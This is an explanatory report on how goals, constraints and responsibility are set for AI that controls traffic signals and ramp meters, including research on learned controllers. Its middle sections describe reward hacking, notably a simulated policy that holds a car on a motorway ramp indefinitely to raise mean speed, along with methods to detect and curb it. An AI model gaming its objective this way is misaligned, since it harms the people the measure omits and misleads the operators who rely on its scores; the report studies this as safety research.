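# Goal constraints, value alignment and responsibility for AI that controls transport infrastructure

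## What the AI controls and who sets its goals

Transport authorities and fleet companies use artificial intelligence to allocate road space, track and airspace, or to advise the staff who do. Such software times traffic lights, controls the rate at which cars join a motorway, proposes routes for aircraft and sends vehicles to customers. Giving one street more green time means more red time for another, so somebody has to tell the software how to weigh the two. Work on goal constraints and value alignment covers how people specify what a system is for and what it may never do, and how closely its behaviour matches what they meant. Questions of responsibility arise when its behaviour doesn't match and somebody gets hurt or waits longer than they should.

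Junction signals are the most familiar case. Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, sort them by how much they respond to traffic. Fixed-time signals follow a timetable that engineers draw up from past traffic counts. Actuated signals, the most common type, use detectors and simple rules to lengthen or shorten a green. Adaptive systems, such as the widely deployed SCATS and SCOOT, continually adjust the timings to observed or predicted traffic. AI is used mostly in adaptive systems, where it can recognise who is at the junction, predict who is about to arrive, or choose the next green.

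The other kinds of infrastructure pose the same problem. A ramp meter is a signal on a motorway slip road that lets cars join a few at a time, which keeps the main road moving but creates a queue on the ramp. Airspace flow management delays or reroutes flights before too many of them reach the same place, and the US Federal Aviation Administration has a tool for this called SMART. Rail traffic management determines which train goes first when two need the same track. Fleet software assigns vehicles to jobs, and in an automated fleet, software also steers and brakes the vehicles.

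Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, play little part in live operations so far. *Large Language Models in Transportation Systems Management and Operations* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 127 reports of such models in traffic, transit and fleet work. It found one live pilot and no sustained routine use; 97 of the reports described offline or simulated tests.

### Systems that recommend and systems that act

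When an AI system only recommends actions, a person decides whether to carry them out. Vancouver began a pilot of this kind on 17 July 2026 with Project Green Light, in which Google studies driving patterns from Google Maps and suggests new signal timings. According to Daily Hive's *City of Vancouver partners with Google's Green Light AI program* (2026), Google has no connection to the signals and does not receive the city's existing timing plans. City engineers decide whether to adopt a suggestion. Boston's engineers have implemented Green Light suggestions at 114 intersections, and City of Boston's *Mayor Wu Announces Expansion of Project Green Light Signal Optimization Program* reports that delay fell by an average of 13.5 per cent in the second phase of the city's pilot.

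Some systems change traffic signals without waiting for human approval. Tees Valley, in north-east England, has a live computer model of its road network, or "digital twin", from the software company Aimsun. It identifies late buses and adjusts the lights to help them. Aimsun's *Award-winning Digital Twin Cuts Delays and Improves Bus Reliability for Tees Valley* (2025) describes the system as running with "full automation and no human involvement".

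The same software might propose one response and carry out another. In its procurement notice *Digital Twin Phase 2* (2025), Tees Valley Combined Authority asks for a module that looks an hour ahead when "offering/automating" traffic measures. Li and colleagues separate a tool's authority to act from the quality of its testing, which is useful because a barely tested tool could have a great deal of authority while a well-tested one may have none.

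Even with a human veto, the choice of goals is not entirely the city's. Green Light's suggestions are meant to reduce stops, idling and emissions, and they are based on driving data. An engineer can reject a suggestion that would be bad for pedestrians, but Green Light would presumably never suggest a change that shortened their wait at a crossing and did nothing for cars.

### The parties, in Tees Valley and Queensland

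The developer is the organisation that builds and updates the controller, the software that chooses the signal phases. The operator runs the controller in service. In Tees Valley, the supplier Yunex Traffic is the developer of FUSION, the main adaptive signal system. The Tees Valley Combined Authority, a regional public body under an elected mayor, bought the system. Neither organisation owns the control centre. The Combined Authority's *Transforming the Tees Valley digital transport network* names Middlesbrough Council as the lead authority for signals across the region and says the Combined Authority is looking to take over the service. CiTTi Magazine's *Tees Valley selects Yunex to operate its traffic solutions* describes the target outcomes as "policy driven". This suggests that the authority's transport policy should set the controller's goals, although somebody still has to turn the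 policy into settings.

Tees Valley Combined Authority's *More Than Six Months Of Waits Slashed On Tees Valley Roads* (20 May 2026) puts the system at 57 co-ordinated sites and 196 traffic signals, and reports 5,000 hours of travel time saved in a year. Those hours come from six monitored sites, and one junction on the A174 accounts for 2,780 of them, so they are weak evidence of savings at the remaining sites. The saving per journey can also be small. For the A66/A135 junction, the authority's *Cutting-Edge Technology Set To Slash Wait Times And Boost Bus Reliability* (2025) gives a saving of up to 300 hours across 500,000 annual journeys, or up to about two seconds each. That may well be worth having, but the authority describes it as time saved for motorists, which leaves out people waiting at the kerb.

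Two Queensland councils have announced trials, and both call theirs an Australian first. The smaller trial covers a single junction in Petrie, north of Brisbane. It is due to start later in 2026, according to City of Moreton Bay's *Green light for Australia-first pilot of AI-powered traffic signalling* (2026), published on 6 July. It aims to reduce needless waiting at red lights and allow priority by type of road user, such as buses or cyclists. Swarco supplies the system, according to ACS's *AI powered traffic lights to free up congested roads*. iTnews' *City of Moreton Bay to trial object detection and AI* reports that the council plans to run the trial there for 12 months, then move to harder sites and finish the pilot in early 2029.

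Brisbane's six-month pilot will cover 37 intersections on two corridors from early 2027. Inside Local Government's *Australian-first AI traffic lights signal new era for Brisbane drivers* lists a consortium of three firms as supplier, a connection to the council's existing SCATS system, and junctions under both council and state control. The promised benefits, including travel times up to 15 per cent shorter, are forecasts. It is clearer here than in most deployments who ranks the road users. According to ПРАЙМ's *Австралия выделит средства на проект по управлению светофорами с помощью ИИ* (2026), a Russian agency's summary of a report by the broadcaster ABC, staff at the city's transport centre will keep control and can set priorities among cars, public transport, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians.

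A fleet company's users have at least signed up for a ride, but almost nobody at a junction chose the system that controls it. Drivers, bus passengers, pedestrians and residents of side streets that receive diverted traffic all have to accept how it runs the signals. In *AI-powered traffic lights trialled*, Mirjalili (2026) raises this issue about the Petrie junction, asking who gets priority on a public road and whether the result is fair and safe.

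### From an instruction to a traffic light

Suppose a council tells its traffic department to reduce congestion in the centre without harming pedestrians. The instruction passes through several layers before a traffic light turns green, and at each layer somebody makes choices that the instruction left open.

The council's sentence belongs to the intent layer, the part of a specification that sets out what the system is for and what it may never do. This layer sits above the software that plans and acts. "Intent layer" is a useful description but not a settled term in transport engineering, and other writers divide specifications differently. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) describes an agent's mission and divides its goals into two kinds. Invariant goals, such as never colliding with anything, must hold all the time, while transient goals, such as parking, end once the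 agent reaches them. Protecting pedestrians is an invariant goal. Reducing congestion fits neither kind well, because a city never finishes doing it, and it becomes an invariant goal only once someone sets a limit on delay. The instruction is also vague about harm. Harm surely includes being run over, but the council has to decide whether it includes a three-minute wait in the rain.

The next layer down is a measurable objective. The council's true objective is a centre that people can get about in. A detector can supply something like vehicle delay, which is a car's actual travel time minus its travel time on an empty road. Delay then serves as the proxy objective, the quantity that the controller optimises in place of the true objective. A controller can score well on a proxy while doing badly on what people wanted, a failure known as reward hacking.

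Constraints express the second half of the council's sentence. A hard constraint must hold for every action, whatever the gain from breaking it. For example, two conflicting streams must never get a green light together. A soft constraint only adds a penalty, say for keeping pedestrians waiting longer than 90 seconds, and enough saved car time can outweigh it. Even hard constraints involve judgements. A person who walks at 1.2 metres a second crosses a 12-metre road in 10 seconds, but someone who walks at 0.8 metres a second takes 15, so whoever sets the minimum crossing time decides whether the constraint protects the slower person. In Moreton Bay, the council is shortening the changeover between conflicting movements so that drivers spend less time facing an all-red junction, "while maintaining safe margins". The council's announcement gives no figure for those margins, although their size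 matters to a slow walker.

The policy sits below the constraints and is the rule the controller uses to choose an action from what it observes, which is different from a council's transport policy. Engineers can write such a rule by hand. At Manly in Sydney, thermal cameras estimate the size of the crowd coming off the ferries, and a SCATS research presentation describes a rule with four thresholds that lengthens the pedestrian green according to crowd size. The stated aim is pedestrian safety. NSW Government's *Wait less, walk safer* reports a 34 per cent drop in people stepping out on the flashing red signal. That measure is a proxy for the deaths and injuries the government wants to prevent.

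The alternative is to let the software learn its policy, usually by reinforcement learning, or trial and error. At each step the software receives a description of the situation (the state), chooses an action, and gets back a number that scores the result (the reward). Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, which is the sum of rewards over time with later ones counting for less: *r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …, where *γ* lies between 0 and 1. In the controller that Kwesiga and colleagues built, the state consists of the number of vehicles in each lane and how long each current green has lasted. Each action selects one of eight pairs of compatible signal phases to run next. The policy is a neural network that gives each pair a probability, and *γ* is 0.99. The reward at each step is −Σ(*d*/300), where *d* is the delay of one vehicle in seconds and the sum runs over every vehicle approaching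 the junction.

Under that formula, a car with 60 seconds of delay takes 0.2 off the reward, and ten such cars take off 2. A pedestrian who has waited at the kerb for four minutes takes off nothing, because the formula has no term for people on foot. Their protection would have to come from the constraints, which this design keeps outside the reward. Before each decision, the software works out which phase pairs the minimum greens and clearance times allow, and gives every other pair so low a score that the policy will not select it. The policy therefore cannot shorten a minimum green to reduce delay. However, these rules do not prevent a pedestrian phase from coming late.

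In a simulated four-way junction, the controller cut average delay by 11 to 32 per cent compared with optimised actuated signals, depending on the traffic movement. A version trained on a single traffic pattern performed worse when demand was very different, but training on varied patterns removed that weakness in the tests. Kwesiga and colleagues think learned controllers still need work before they are ready for real streets. Commercial suppliers may well use other methods.

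The equipment is the bottom layer, and it limits every layer above it. The Petrie junction is to get four cameras, two lidar sensors (which measure distance with laser light) and a new controller cabinet, while the old wire loops in the road surface stay in use. The loops detect vehicles, so a council that wants to count waiting pedestrians has to buy sensors that can detect them. Otherwise, the upper layers will include a promise about pedestrians that no sensor can check.

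### Four senses of responsibility

Suppose a driver at the council's junction pulls away without looking and hits an elderly man who is still crossing. An engineer had set the crossing time for brisk walkers, and the controller had ended the pedestrian phase at the permitted minimum. Asking who was responsible combines several questions. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) separates them into four, drawing on a classification by the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart.

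Causal responsibility, the broadest sense, means only having been a cause. Porter and colleagues suggest testing whether something was a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. The short crossing time, the controller's switch and the driver's inattention all pass this test. The man's walking pace also passes, which shows that causal responsibility implies little about blame.

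Role responsibility means having a task or a duty. The engineer had a duty to choose a safe crossing time, and the council probably had a duty to check it. The controller had the task of switching the lights, but Porter and colleagues hold that an AI system cannot bear moral or legal duties. They also say a duty assigned to a person should be clear, achievable with the support available, and free of conflict with the person's other duties. An engineer ordered to cut car delay by a fixed date may, through no fault of their own, have a duty that conflicts with choosing a safe crossing time.

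Moral responsibility is about deserving blame or praise. *What's my role?* (2024), which discusses safety-critical AI, gives the usual view that causing harm is generally necessary for moral responsibility but never enough. The engineer is to blame if they knew that older people used the crossing and ignored it, but much less so if the council had given them the wrong survey. Porter and colleagues exclude the controller from moral responsibility too because, they argue, it cannot choose to act otherwise.

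Legal liability means being open to a legal sanction, which may be compensation, a court order or punishment. An organisation can be liable even if nobody on its staff is to blame, because some legal duties are absolute and apply whatever the effort or cost of meeting them. A duty can also pass to another organisation without the blame for earlier mistakes passing with it. If the Combined Authority takes over the Tees Valley control centre, it will become responsible for monitoring those 196 signals, but whoever chose a bad setting before the handover will still be to blame for it.

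## How a mis-stated traffic goal leads the AI astray

The short crossing time in the council example was a bad setting, and an engineer could find it by checking one number. A mistake in the objective is harder to notice, because the controller's scores can keep improving while it does something nobody wanted. Researchers had already reported scattered cases of such reward hacking, many of them in games and toy grid worlds. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied it systematically in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained controllers on nine flawed objectives in four simulated tasks: road traffic, pandemic rules, insulin dosing and an Atari game. Four of the objectives concerned traffic, and the clearest of these involves a motorway merge.

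### The car that stopped merging

The experiment ran in Flow, a simulator built on the widely used traffic model SUMO. Cars on a ramp try to join a straight stretch of motorway. Most cars follow a standard formula for human driving, in which each car goes as fast as it can but slows down when it gets too close to the one ahead. A learned policy drives the rest. It sets each car's acceleration based on the position and speed of that car and of the cars directly in front and behind.

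The true objective was short commutes without much acceleration. Pan and colleagues used a proxy that sounds nearly the same, the mean velocity of the vehicles. They trained neural networks of different sizes on the proxy and scored the resulting policies on the true objective.

Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the motorway traffic slightly. Larger networks learned to keep the car stopped on the ramp. Nobody on the motorway had to slow down for a joining car, so mean velocity rose. The mean commute got much longer because the people in the stopped car never arrived.

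Keeping cars on the ramp can raise the mean speed. In a made-up example, 18 cars are on the motorway and 2 are on the ramp. If the ramp cars merge, all 20 travel at 20 metres a second, so the mean is 20. If they stay put, the 18 motorway cars travel at 25 and the other 2 at zero, so the mean is higher, at (18 × 25 + 2 × 0) / 20 = 22.5, even though two cars never arrive.

Blocking the ramp raises mean velocity only because the ramp cars are a small minority. With 4 cars on the ramp and 16 on the motorway, blocking and merging both give a mean of 20, and with 5 on the ramp, blocking gives a lower mean than merging. Whether blocking also reduces total travel time depends on how long the ramp cars wait. Over a 2-kilometre stretch, each motorway car saves 20 seconds when nobody merges, or 360 seconds for all 18, so holding the two ramp cars reduces total travel time as long as each loses less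 than three minutes. Ramp meters deliberately impose roughly this kind of short hold. But mean velocity stays the same however long the ramp cars wait, so an AI that maximises it has no reason to end the hold.

Mean velocity was a reasonable choice. *Correlated Proxies* (2024), a later paper that reran the merge task, found that higher mean speeds went with shorter total commute times in simulated human-like driving. It attributes the failure to the fact that human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so the relationship had never held for that behaviour. A city that compared mean speed with commute times in its own traffic records would presumably find the same reassuring pattern.

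The rerun's scores are total commute time in thousands, with a negative sign, so values closer to zero are better. Human-like driving scored −2.28, while the policy trained on mean velocity scored −57.38, about 25 times worse. A policy trained directly on commute time scored −0.93, so the learning method could beat human-like driving when it had the right objective.

Other researchers now use the merge task to test remedies. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill use comparisons of behaviour to correct the objective (*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, 2025). Liu, Sun and Zheng train against the worst plausible version of the objective (*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, 2026).

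### Wrong weights, wrong concept, wrong scope

Pan and colleagues sort flawed proxies into three types. In misweighting, the proxy includes the right things but gives them the wrong relative weights. For example, if a city wants short commutes but also wants to limit acceleration because it increases carbon emissions, a proxy that penalizes acceleration too little produces fast journeys but too much carbon. An ontological error uses the wrong concept, such as velocity instead of commute time. An error of scope measures the right thing over too small an area or too short a time. In their example, a city monitors speeds only on its highways to save money, which pushes congestion onto local streets.

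The four traffic proxies covered all three types:

| Flaw in the proxy | Type of error | Did the true objective suffer? | Sudden shift as networks grew? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too small a penalty on acceleration | Weights | No | No |
| Too small a penalty on lane changes | Weights | Yes | Yes |
| Mean velocity in place of commute time | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Velocity monitored only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |

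So three of the four proxies did harm. Pan and colleagues observe that proxies very closely correlated with the true objective did not lead to reward hacking. That may explain the harmless proxy, because a car that gets through without stopping has little need to accelerate hard, whatever the penalty.

Designers of ramp meters know that the goal has to include the ramp queue. *Ramp Metering Control via Hybrid State Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a learned meter with a much fuller reward. The reward adds up speeds at the merge (with a weight of 1.5), upstream (1) and downstream (0.5), each as a fraction of free-flow speed, and subtracts penalties for crowded lanes and for the ramp queue, measured as a fraction of the ramp's capacity. A further penalty, with a weight of 20, starts when the queue passes 90 per cent of capacity, to discourage cars from backing up into the streets.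 According to the paper, this is a soft penalty and does not guarantee that the queue will stay on the ramp.

We can also test this reward with the invented numbers from the merge example. Suppose free-flow speed is 30 metres a second and the ramp holds 20 cars. If keeping two cars on the ramp makes traffic 5 metres a second faster in all three zones, the speed terms rise by 3 × 5/30 = 0.5, while the queue penalty is only 2/20 = 0.1, so holding the cars increases the reward. The penalty cancels that gain only when about ten cars are waiting, so the reward protects drivers on a busy ramp better than a driver alone on a quiet one. Queue length is a proxy for waiting time, and the formula has no term for how long any one driver has waited. A minimum release rate would limit that wait.

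### Sudden failures and the attempt to detect them

In the three harmful traffic cases, performance on the true objective dropped sharply once the networks reached a certain size, when the policy switched to a different kind of behaviour. Pan and colleagues call these drops phase transitions, by analogy with water freezing or boiling. An authority that extrapolated from decent results with a few small controllers would have had no warning of the drop.

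In another traffic test, Pan and colleagues kept the network the same and rounded its chosen accelerations to coarser or finer steps. Finer steps barely changed the proxy score but made the true score worse, so the precision of control can cause trouble as well as network size. A supplier's upgrade to more precise control could in principle do the same to a system that had behaved well for years, which is a reason to repeat the acceptance tests after an upgrade.

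Those tests need to measure the true objective, which in traffic control may be observable only occasionally, or never. Pan and colleagues therefore built a benchmark, Polynomaly, to find out whether a bad policy can be detected from its behaviour alone. The detector gets a trusted policy, a fairly small network that people have checked and found acceptable but not excellent. It then runs an unknown policy in simulation. Every ten steps, it compares how likely each policy would be to take each possible action in the situation the unknown policy has reached.

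One way to score the difference between the two policies is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, ½KL(*P*‖*M*) + ½KL(*Q*‖*M*), where *P* and *Q* are their action probabilities, *M* is the average of *P* and *Q*, and KL is a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The divergence is zero when the policies would act identically and grows as they differ more. The detector averages it over the run and flags the unknown policy as suspicious if the average is high.

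Pan and colleagues measure the detector's accuracy by AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen bad policy a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing gives 50 per cent. The detector reached 88.9 per cent for wrong weights at a lane bottleneck, 81.0 per cent for wrong weights at the merge, 74.6 per cent for wrong scope, and 52.7 per cent when mean velocity replaced commute time as the goal, the case with the stopped car.

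That is a poor result, given that any passenger in the car would report the failure within minutes. This may be because the two policies differ sharply only briefly, as the car comes to a halt, and averaging over the whole run dilutes the difference. A detector that used the range of a related distance measure instead of its mean did better on this case, at 71.4 per cent, but reached only 57.1 per cent on the scope error. None of the three detectors Pan and colleagues tried did well on every task.

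The percentages also rest on few policies. The four traffic tasks have 61 in total, and one of the researchers had labelled 32 of them problematic. The bottleneck task had 9 problematic policies and 3 acceptable ones, which makes 27 possible pairs, so 88.9 per cent means that the detector ranked 24 pairs correctly. The labels are also relative, because they depend on how each policy's true score compared with the others'. This may be why all four tasks include problematic policies even though only three of the proxies caused harm.

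If an operator's dashboard displays mean speed, it will show an improvement on the day the controller starts blocking the ramp. Average journey time can also mislead if it covers only completed journeys, because the blocked cars never complete theirs. The longest current wait on each ramp would reveal the problem at once, and measuring it requires only a detector on the ramp. Comparing the controller with a trusted policy is a useful second check, but on these results it cannot replace measuring what happens to the people who wait.

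### How far the experiment carries

All of this happened in simulation, and the learned policy drove cars rather than controlling a signal. The nearest equivalent for infrastructure would be a ramp meter stuck on red or a side street that never gets a green. Signal controllers usually work within rules that limit such failures, but the rules may have gaps. For example, Kwesiga and colleagues' controller allows late pedestrian phases. A long wait is therefore a more realistic worry for signals than a permanent block.

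Pan and colleagues also designed their proxies to be flawed, so the finding that three out of four were harmful cannot be used to estimate how often traffic engineers get an objective wrong. Across all four tasks, five of the nine proxies did harm. Operators also cannot use the experiment to predict the size at which a commercial controller might change its behaviour. The trusted policy in the mean-velocity task had a single hidden layer of only four units, and Pan and colleagues caution that a larger network is not always more capable.

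People can also disagree about which objective is the "true" one. In the insulin task, Pan and colleagues treated health risk as the proxy and the cost to the patient as the true objective. *Correlated Proxies* used the same task with the two reversed. A policy that keeps the patient healthy at great expense is therefore reward hacking in the first version and a success in the second. In traffic, hardly anyone would defend the car that never leaves the ramp, but the right penalty for a lane change is debatable, and someone has to settle it before anyone can say that a controller has gone astray.

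### Congestion moved out of sight on real roads

Minnesota had a dispute over ramp waits about two decades before the merge experiment. By the late 1990s, conventional meters in Minneapolis and Saint Paul were making some drivers wait more than 20 minutes. In Streets.mn's *Metering Motoring* (2014), the transport researcher David Levinson recalls that the engineers did not see ramp delay as an important metric. They reasoned that if the motorway carried more cars at higher speeds, total delay must be falling. The state legislature was not persuaded and forced the transport department to switch off all roughly 430 meters for several weeks in autumn 2000.

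The engineers were mostly right about the total. Cambridge Systematics' *Twin Cities Ramp Meter Evaluation* (2001) found that without the meters, the average trip along the test stretches took 2.5 minutes longer, an increase of 22 per cent, while the average ramp wait of 2.3 minutes almost disappeared. Seasonally adjusted crashes rose by 26 per cent. Drivers as a group did better with the meters, so this was not reward hacking in the sense of the merge experiment.

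Motorway speed had nevertheless overstated the benefit of metering. Once the evaluation counted time on the ramps, metering saved only 25,121 hours of ordinary travel time a year across the region. The bigger gain was in reliability, with 2.6 million fewer hours of unexpected delay. The average wait of 2.3 minutes also concealed 20-minute queues. MnDOT's *Twin Cities Metro Area Ramp Meter Study*, the state's account of what it changed, describes a new system, introduced in 2002, that monitors waits automatically and limits them to four minutes on local ramps and two minutes between motorways. MnDOT tells drivers that the ramp queue is why a meter sometimes runs fast when the motorway is already stop-and-go.

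The evaluation was also too narrow in scope. Motorway traffic fell by 9 per cent when the meters went off, yet the parallel streets in the study showed no significant change overall. Cambridge Systematics thought the missing cars had most likely moved to other times of day and to local streets that nobody was observing. If so, the meters had been keeping traffic off those streets, a benefit that the study could not count. Traffic on the parallel streets also changed in ways that the overall figure does not show. On Marshall, for example, Cambridge Systematics recorded 40 per cent more eastbound traffic in the afternoon and 40 per cent less westbound traffic in the morning.

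Adaptive signals can shift delay in a similar way. *Before and After-Implementation Studies of Advanced Signal Control Technologies in Florida* (Elefteriadou, Manjunatha and colleagues, 2019) compared eight main roads before and after such systems were installed. Travel time along the roads fell by an average of 9.36 per cent, excluding one road in Gainesville where the system made things worse and was removed. Queues on the main roads shortened by 15.57 per cent, but queues on the side streets lengthened by 16.98 per cent. The side streets still passed about as many cars as before, and they may well have had less traffic to begin with, so the trade could have been a good one. But a city that measured only the main roads would have missed the longer queues on the side streets.

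According to guidance from FHWA, the US federal highway agency, many studies of adaptive signals report only end-to-end travel time on the main road and neglect drivers who turn off or cross it. Pedestrians are even easier to leave out. *Whose time do traffic signals save?* (Levinson, 2026) estimates that the average delay at 168 intersections in Sydney is 39.8 seconds per pedestrian crossing, if everyone waits for the signal, and 10.4 seconds per detected vehicle. A measure of vehicle delay alone would not reveal this difference, whether or not it is fair.

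Navigation apps are the best-documented case of traffic moving onto streets that the objective leaves out. Each recommendation is meant to give one driver a quick trip, without accounting for the people who live along the shortcut. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated navigation systems are still wreaking havoc on small towns’ streets* describes worn-out minor roads and new dangers for pedestrians in places not built for heavy traffic. *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024) simulated routes from Google Maps, TomTom, Bing Maps and Mapbox on real road networks. In heavy traffic, the services cut carbon emissions when few drivers used them, but this benefit shrank, and in some cases reversed, as more drivers did.

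As in the merge experiment, the people who lost out in these road cases were those the measure didn't count, but none of the cases involves a learned controller that discovered a loophole in its reward. In Minnesota, people chose the measure and conventional equipment followed it. Minnesota could change its own meters, whereas mayors who want the apps to keep drivers on the main roads have to persuade Google or Apple. AlgorithmWatch reports that nobody outside those companies knows exactly how the apps calculate the best route.

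## Keeping the optimiser close to the intended goal

A road authority that finds a fault in its measure can replace it, as Minnesota did when it began to monitor ramp waits. The new measure will probably have gaps too, because nobody can list in advance everything people want from a road. Some researchers therefore accept that the proxy is flawed and try to stop the controller from exploiting the flaws. They have tested several methods on the motorway merge, where the unrestrained policy learned to hold a car on the ramp indefinitely.

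### A proxy that works under ordinary behaviour

*Correlated Proxies* starts from how designers choose a proxy. They picture ordinary behaviour, which the paper calls the base policy, and pick a quantity that tracks the goal as long as people behave that way. In the merge task, the base policy is the simulated human-like driving.

Under this definition, a quantity is a proxy only if it correlates positively with the true objective (*r* > 0) across the situations and actions that arise under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for that proxy has a lower true return than the base policy.

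Both parts of the definition exclude cases that people would not call hacking. If an engineer told a controller to maximise travel time, traffic would be terrible, but this would not count as hacking because longer travel time was never a sensible proxy for good traffic. A controller that improves only slightly on human driving is disappointing, but it has not hacked anything. An earlier definition treated a proxy as unhackable only if it was a rescaled copy of the true objective, and almost no practical measure meets that condition.

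The correlation between the proxy and the true objective holds only for the base policy's behaviour. Elsewhere they can differ by any amount, and a car that never leaves the ramp is well outside normal driving. This suggests letting the controller pursue the proxy but penalising it for departing from the base policy's behaviour.

### Measuring the distance from familiar behaviour

To set the charge, engineers need a measure of how far a policy has moved. *Correlated Proxies* uses the occupancy measure, which is the share of time that a policy spends in each situation taking each action, with later moments counting for less:

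*μ*(*s*, *a*) = (1 − *γ*) × the expected value of Σ *γ*ᵗ · 1{*s*ₜ = *s* and *a*ₜ = *a*}

The term 1{…} equals 1 when the policy is in situation *s* and takes action *a* at time *t*, and 0 otherwise. The factor (1 − *γ*) makes the shares add up to 1. A policy's return, scaled by the same factor, is the average reward weighted by these shares. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same return under every objective, including one that nobody has written down.

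The chi-squared divergence compares the occupancy measure of a new policy with that of the base policy:

*χ*² = Σ *μ*ₙₑw(*s*, *a*)² / *μ*_base(*s*, *a*) − 1

The divergence is zero when the two policies match, and it rises steeply when the new policy spends time in states the base policy rarely reaches. Suppose a ramp car stands still 1 per cent of the time under the base policy, and group all other states as "moving". A policy under which the car stands still 2 per cent of the time has a divergence of about 0.01. If the car stands still half the time, the divergence is 0.5²/0.01 + 0.5²/0.99 − 1, or about 24. If the car never stood still under the base policy, any policy under which it sometimes did would have an infinite divergence.

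### What the penalty guarantees

Let *G*_true be the new policy's gain in true return over the base policy, and *G*_proxy its gain in proxy return, each in standard deviations of the corresponding reward under the base policy. *Correlated Proxies* proves that

*G*_true ≥ (1/*r*) × [*G*_proxy − √((1 − *r*²) · *χ*²)]

The proof splits the proxy into a part that follows the true objective and a leftover that is uncorrelated with it. Under the base policy, the leftover has an average of zero and a variance of 1 − *r*². A new policy can raise that average only by spending more time where the leftover is high, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality caps this gain at √((1 − *r*²) · *χ*²). Any proxy gain above the cap must come from the true objective.

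For example, suppose the correlation is 0.8 and a policy gains one standard deviation on the proxy. If √*χ*² is 1.5, the cap is 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9, so the true return has risen by at least (1 − 0.9)/0.8, or 0.125 standard deviations. If √*χ*² is 2, the cap is 1.2 and the bound falls to −0.25. The policy may still be an improvement, but the formula no longer rules out harm.

The training objective follows from the bound. The controller maximises its proxy return minus *λ*√*χ*², where *λ* = *σ*√(1 − *r*²) and *σ* is the standard deviation of the proxy under the base policy. Raising the correlation *r* from 0.3 to 0.9 only roughly halves the penalty weight *λ*, from 0.95*σ* to 0.44*σ*, and even a proxy with a correlation of 0.99 needs a weight of 0.14*σ*.

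The base policy scores zero on the bound, so a policy that maximises the bound cannot do worse than the base policy, but it may not do better. *Correlated Proxies* constructs problems in which the bound never rises above zero even though some policy beats the base policy on both the proxy and the true objective. The guarantee against doing worse assumes that the designers know *r* and that the new policy stays out of situations the base policy never enters. In practice, nobody can compute the divergence exactly for a complex task, so a second neural network estimates it by learning to distinguish the two policies' behaviour. Errors in the estimate weaken the guarantee.

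### The penalty on the merge

With the best chi-squared penalty on situations and actions together, the median true reward on the merge over five training runs was −1.15 thousand, compared with −2.28 thousand for human-like driving, −57.38 thousand without a penalty and −0.93 thousand for training on the true objective. The penalty therefore prevented the blocked ramp and achieved about 84 per cent of the improvement over human-like driving gained by training on the true objective.

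That result depends on the penalty's weight, as the full set of runs shows. The middle column below gives the correlation that would justify each weight, calculated by inverting the formula for *λ*.

| Penalty weight, as a share of *σ* | Correlation that would justify it | Median true reward (thousands) | Standard deviation across runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.999 | −54.35 | 2.81 |
| 0.1 | 0.995 | −1.35 | 30.28 |
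| 0.2 | 0.98 | −1.15 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | −1.38 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0 | −1.85 | 0.29 |

At a weight of 0.1*σ*, the median looks fine, but the large spread means at least one of the five runs went badly wrong. At half that weight, the typical run failed. The researchers picked the best weight using the true reward, which a city often cannot see. The bottom row shows that a cautious authority with no idea of the correlation could use the full weight of *σ* and, on this task, still do better than human-like driving.

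Chatbot developers commonly use a simpler penalty, which compares the probabilities of the actions that two policies would take and ignores the situations that result. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that gives one response to one prompt, but not for a traffic controller, because small differences in its actions add up over many steps. For example, a driving policy that behaves normally except for a 1 per cent chance of stopping for good at each step differs little from a normal driver at any one step, but has a 95 per cent chance of stopping during the 300 steps of a merge run.

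In the insulin task, too, policies that gave only slightly less insulin at each step drifted far outside healthy glucose levels. No penalty on actions improved on the base policy's score of −72.6 thousand, while the occupancy penalty reached −47.6 thousand. *Correlated Proxies* also proves that a broad family of action penalties can't give a general guarantee, because for each one there is a task in which a policy improves its penalised score while its true return falls. But on the merge, the best action penalty scored −1.29, only a little behind the occupancy penalty, so an engineer who tested only on that task might see little reason to use the harder method.

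### Repairing the objective from comparisons

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues correct the proxy reward instead of holding the controller near a base policy. Their method adds a learned correction *g* to the proxy reward, and the controller maximises the sum. The correction starts at zero. In each round, the method trains a policy on the current corrected reward, runs it in simulation, and pairs its runs with runs of a reference policy. A judge picks the better run in each pair, and the method refits *g* to all the judge's choices so far.

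The fitting uses a standard formula for choices. Under this formula, a judge comparing two runs with total corrected rewards *A* and *B* prefers the first with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(*B* − *A*)). A correction fits well when it makes the judge's actual answers likely.

In the merging task, the original proxy gives a high score to a run in which the car blocks the ramp. A judge who prefers the run with normal merging exposes the mistake, which the method could fix by raising the reward for merging or lowering the reward for standing still. It favours lowering the reward for standing still, because Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect most harmful proxies to reward something bad too highly. To do this, it penalises any change to the score of the preferred run. It also penalises changes to pairs that the original proxy already ranked correctly. Both penalties fade over the rounds in case the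 proxy instead rewards something good too little.

The method produced better policies than the reference policy in all four test tasks. Its advantage over other methods was weakest in traffic, the only task where it never had a statistically significant lead over all of them. After two updates, it did about as well on the traffic merge as a method that learned the whole objective from comparisons, without starting from a proxy. This is only weak evidence that a city with a rough measure of good traffic would save work by starting from that measure.

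New policies trained on the repaired traffic objective from different random starting points came close to the best achievable performance, and longer training did no harm. In the insulin task, however, much longer training eventually made the results worse, so a repaired objective still needs checks when a supplier trains a controller for longer than before.

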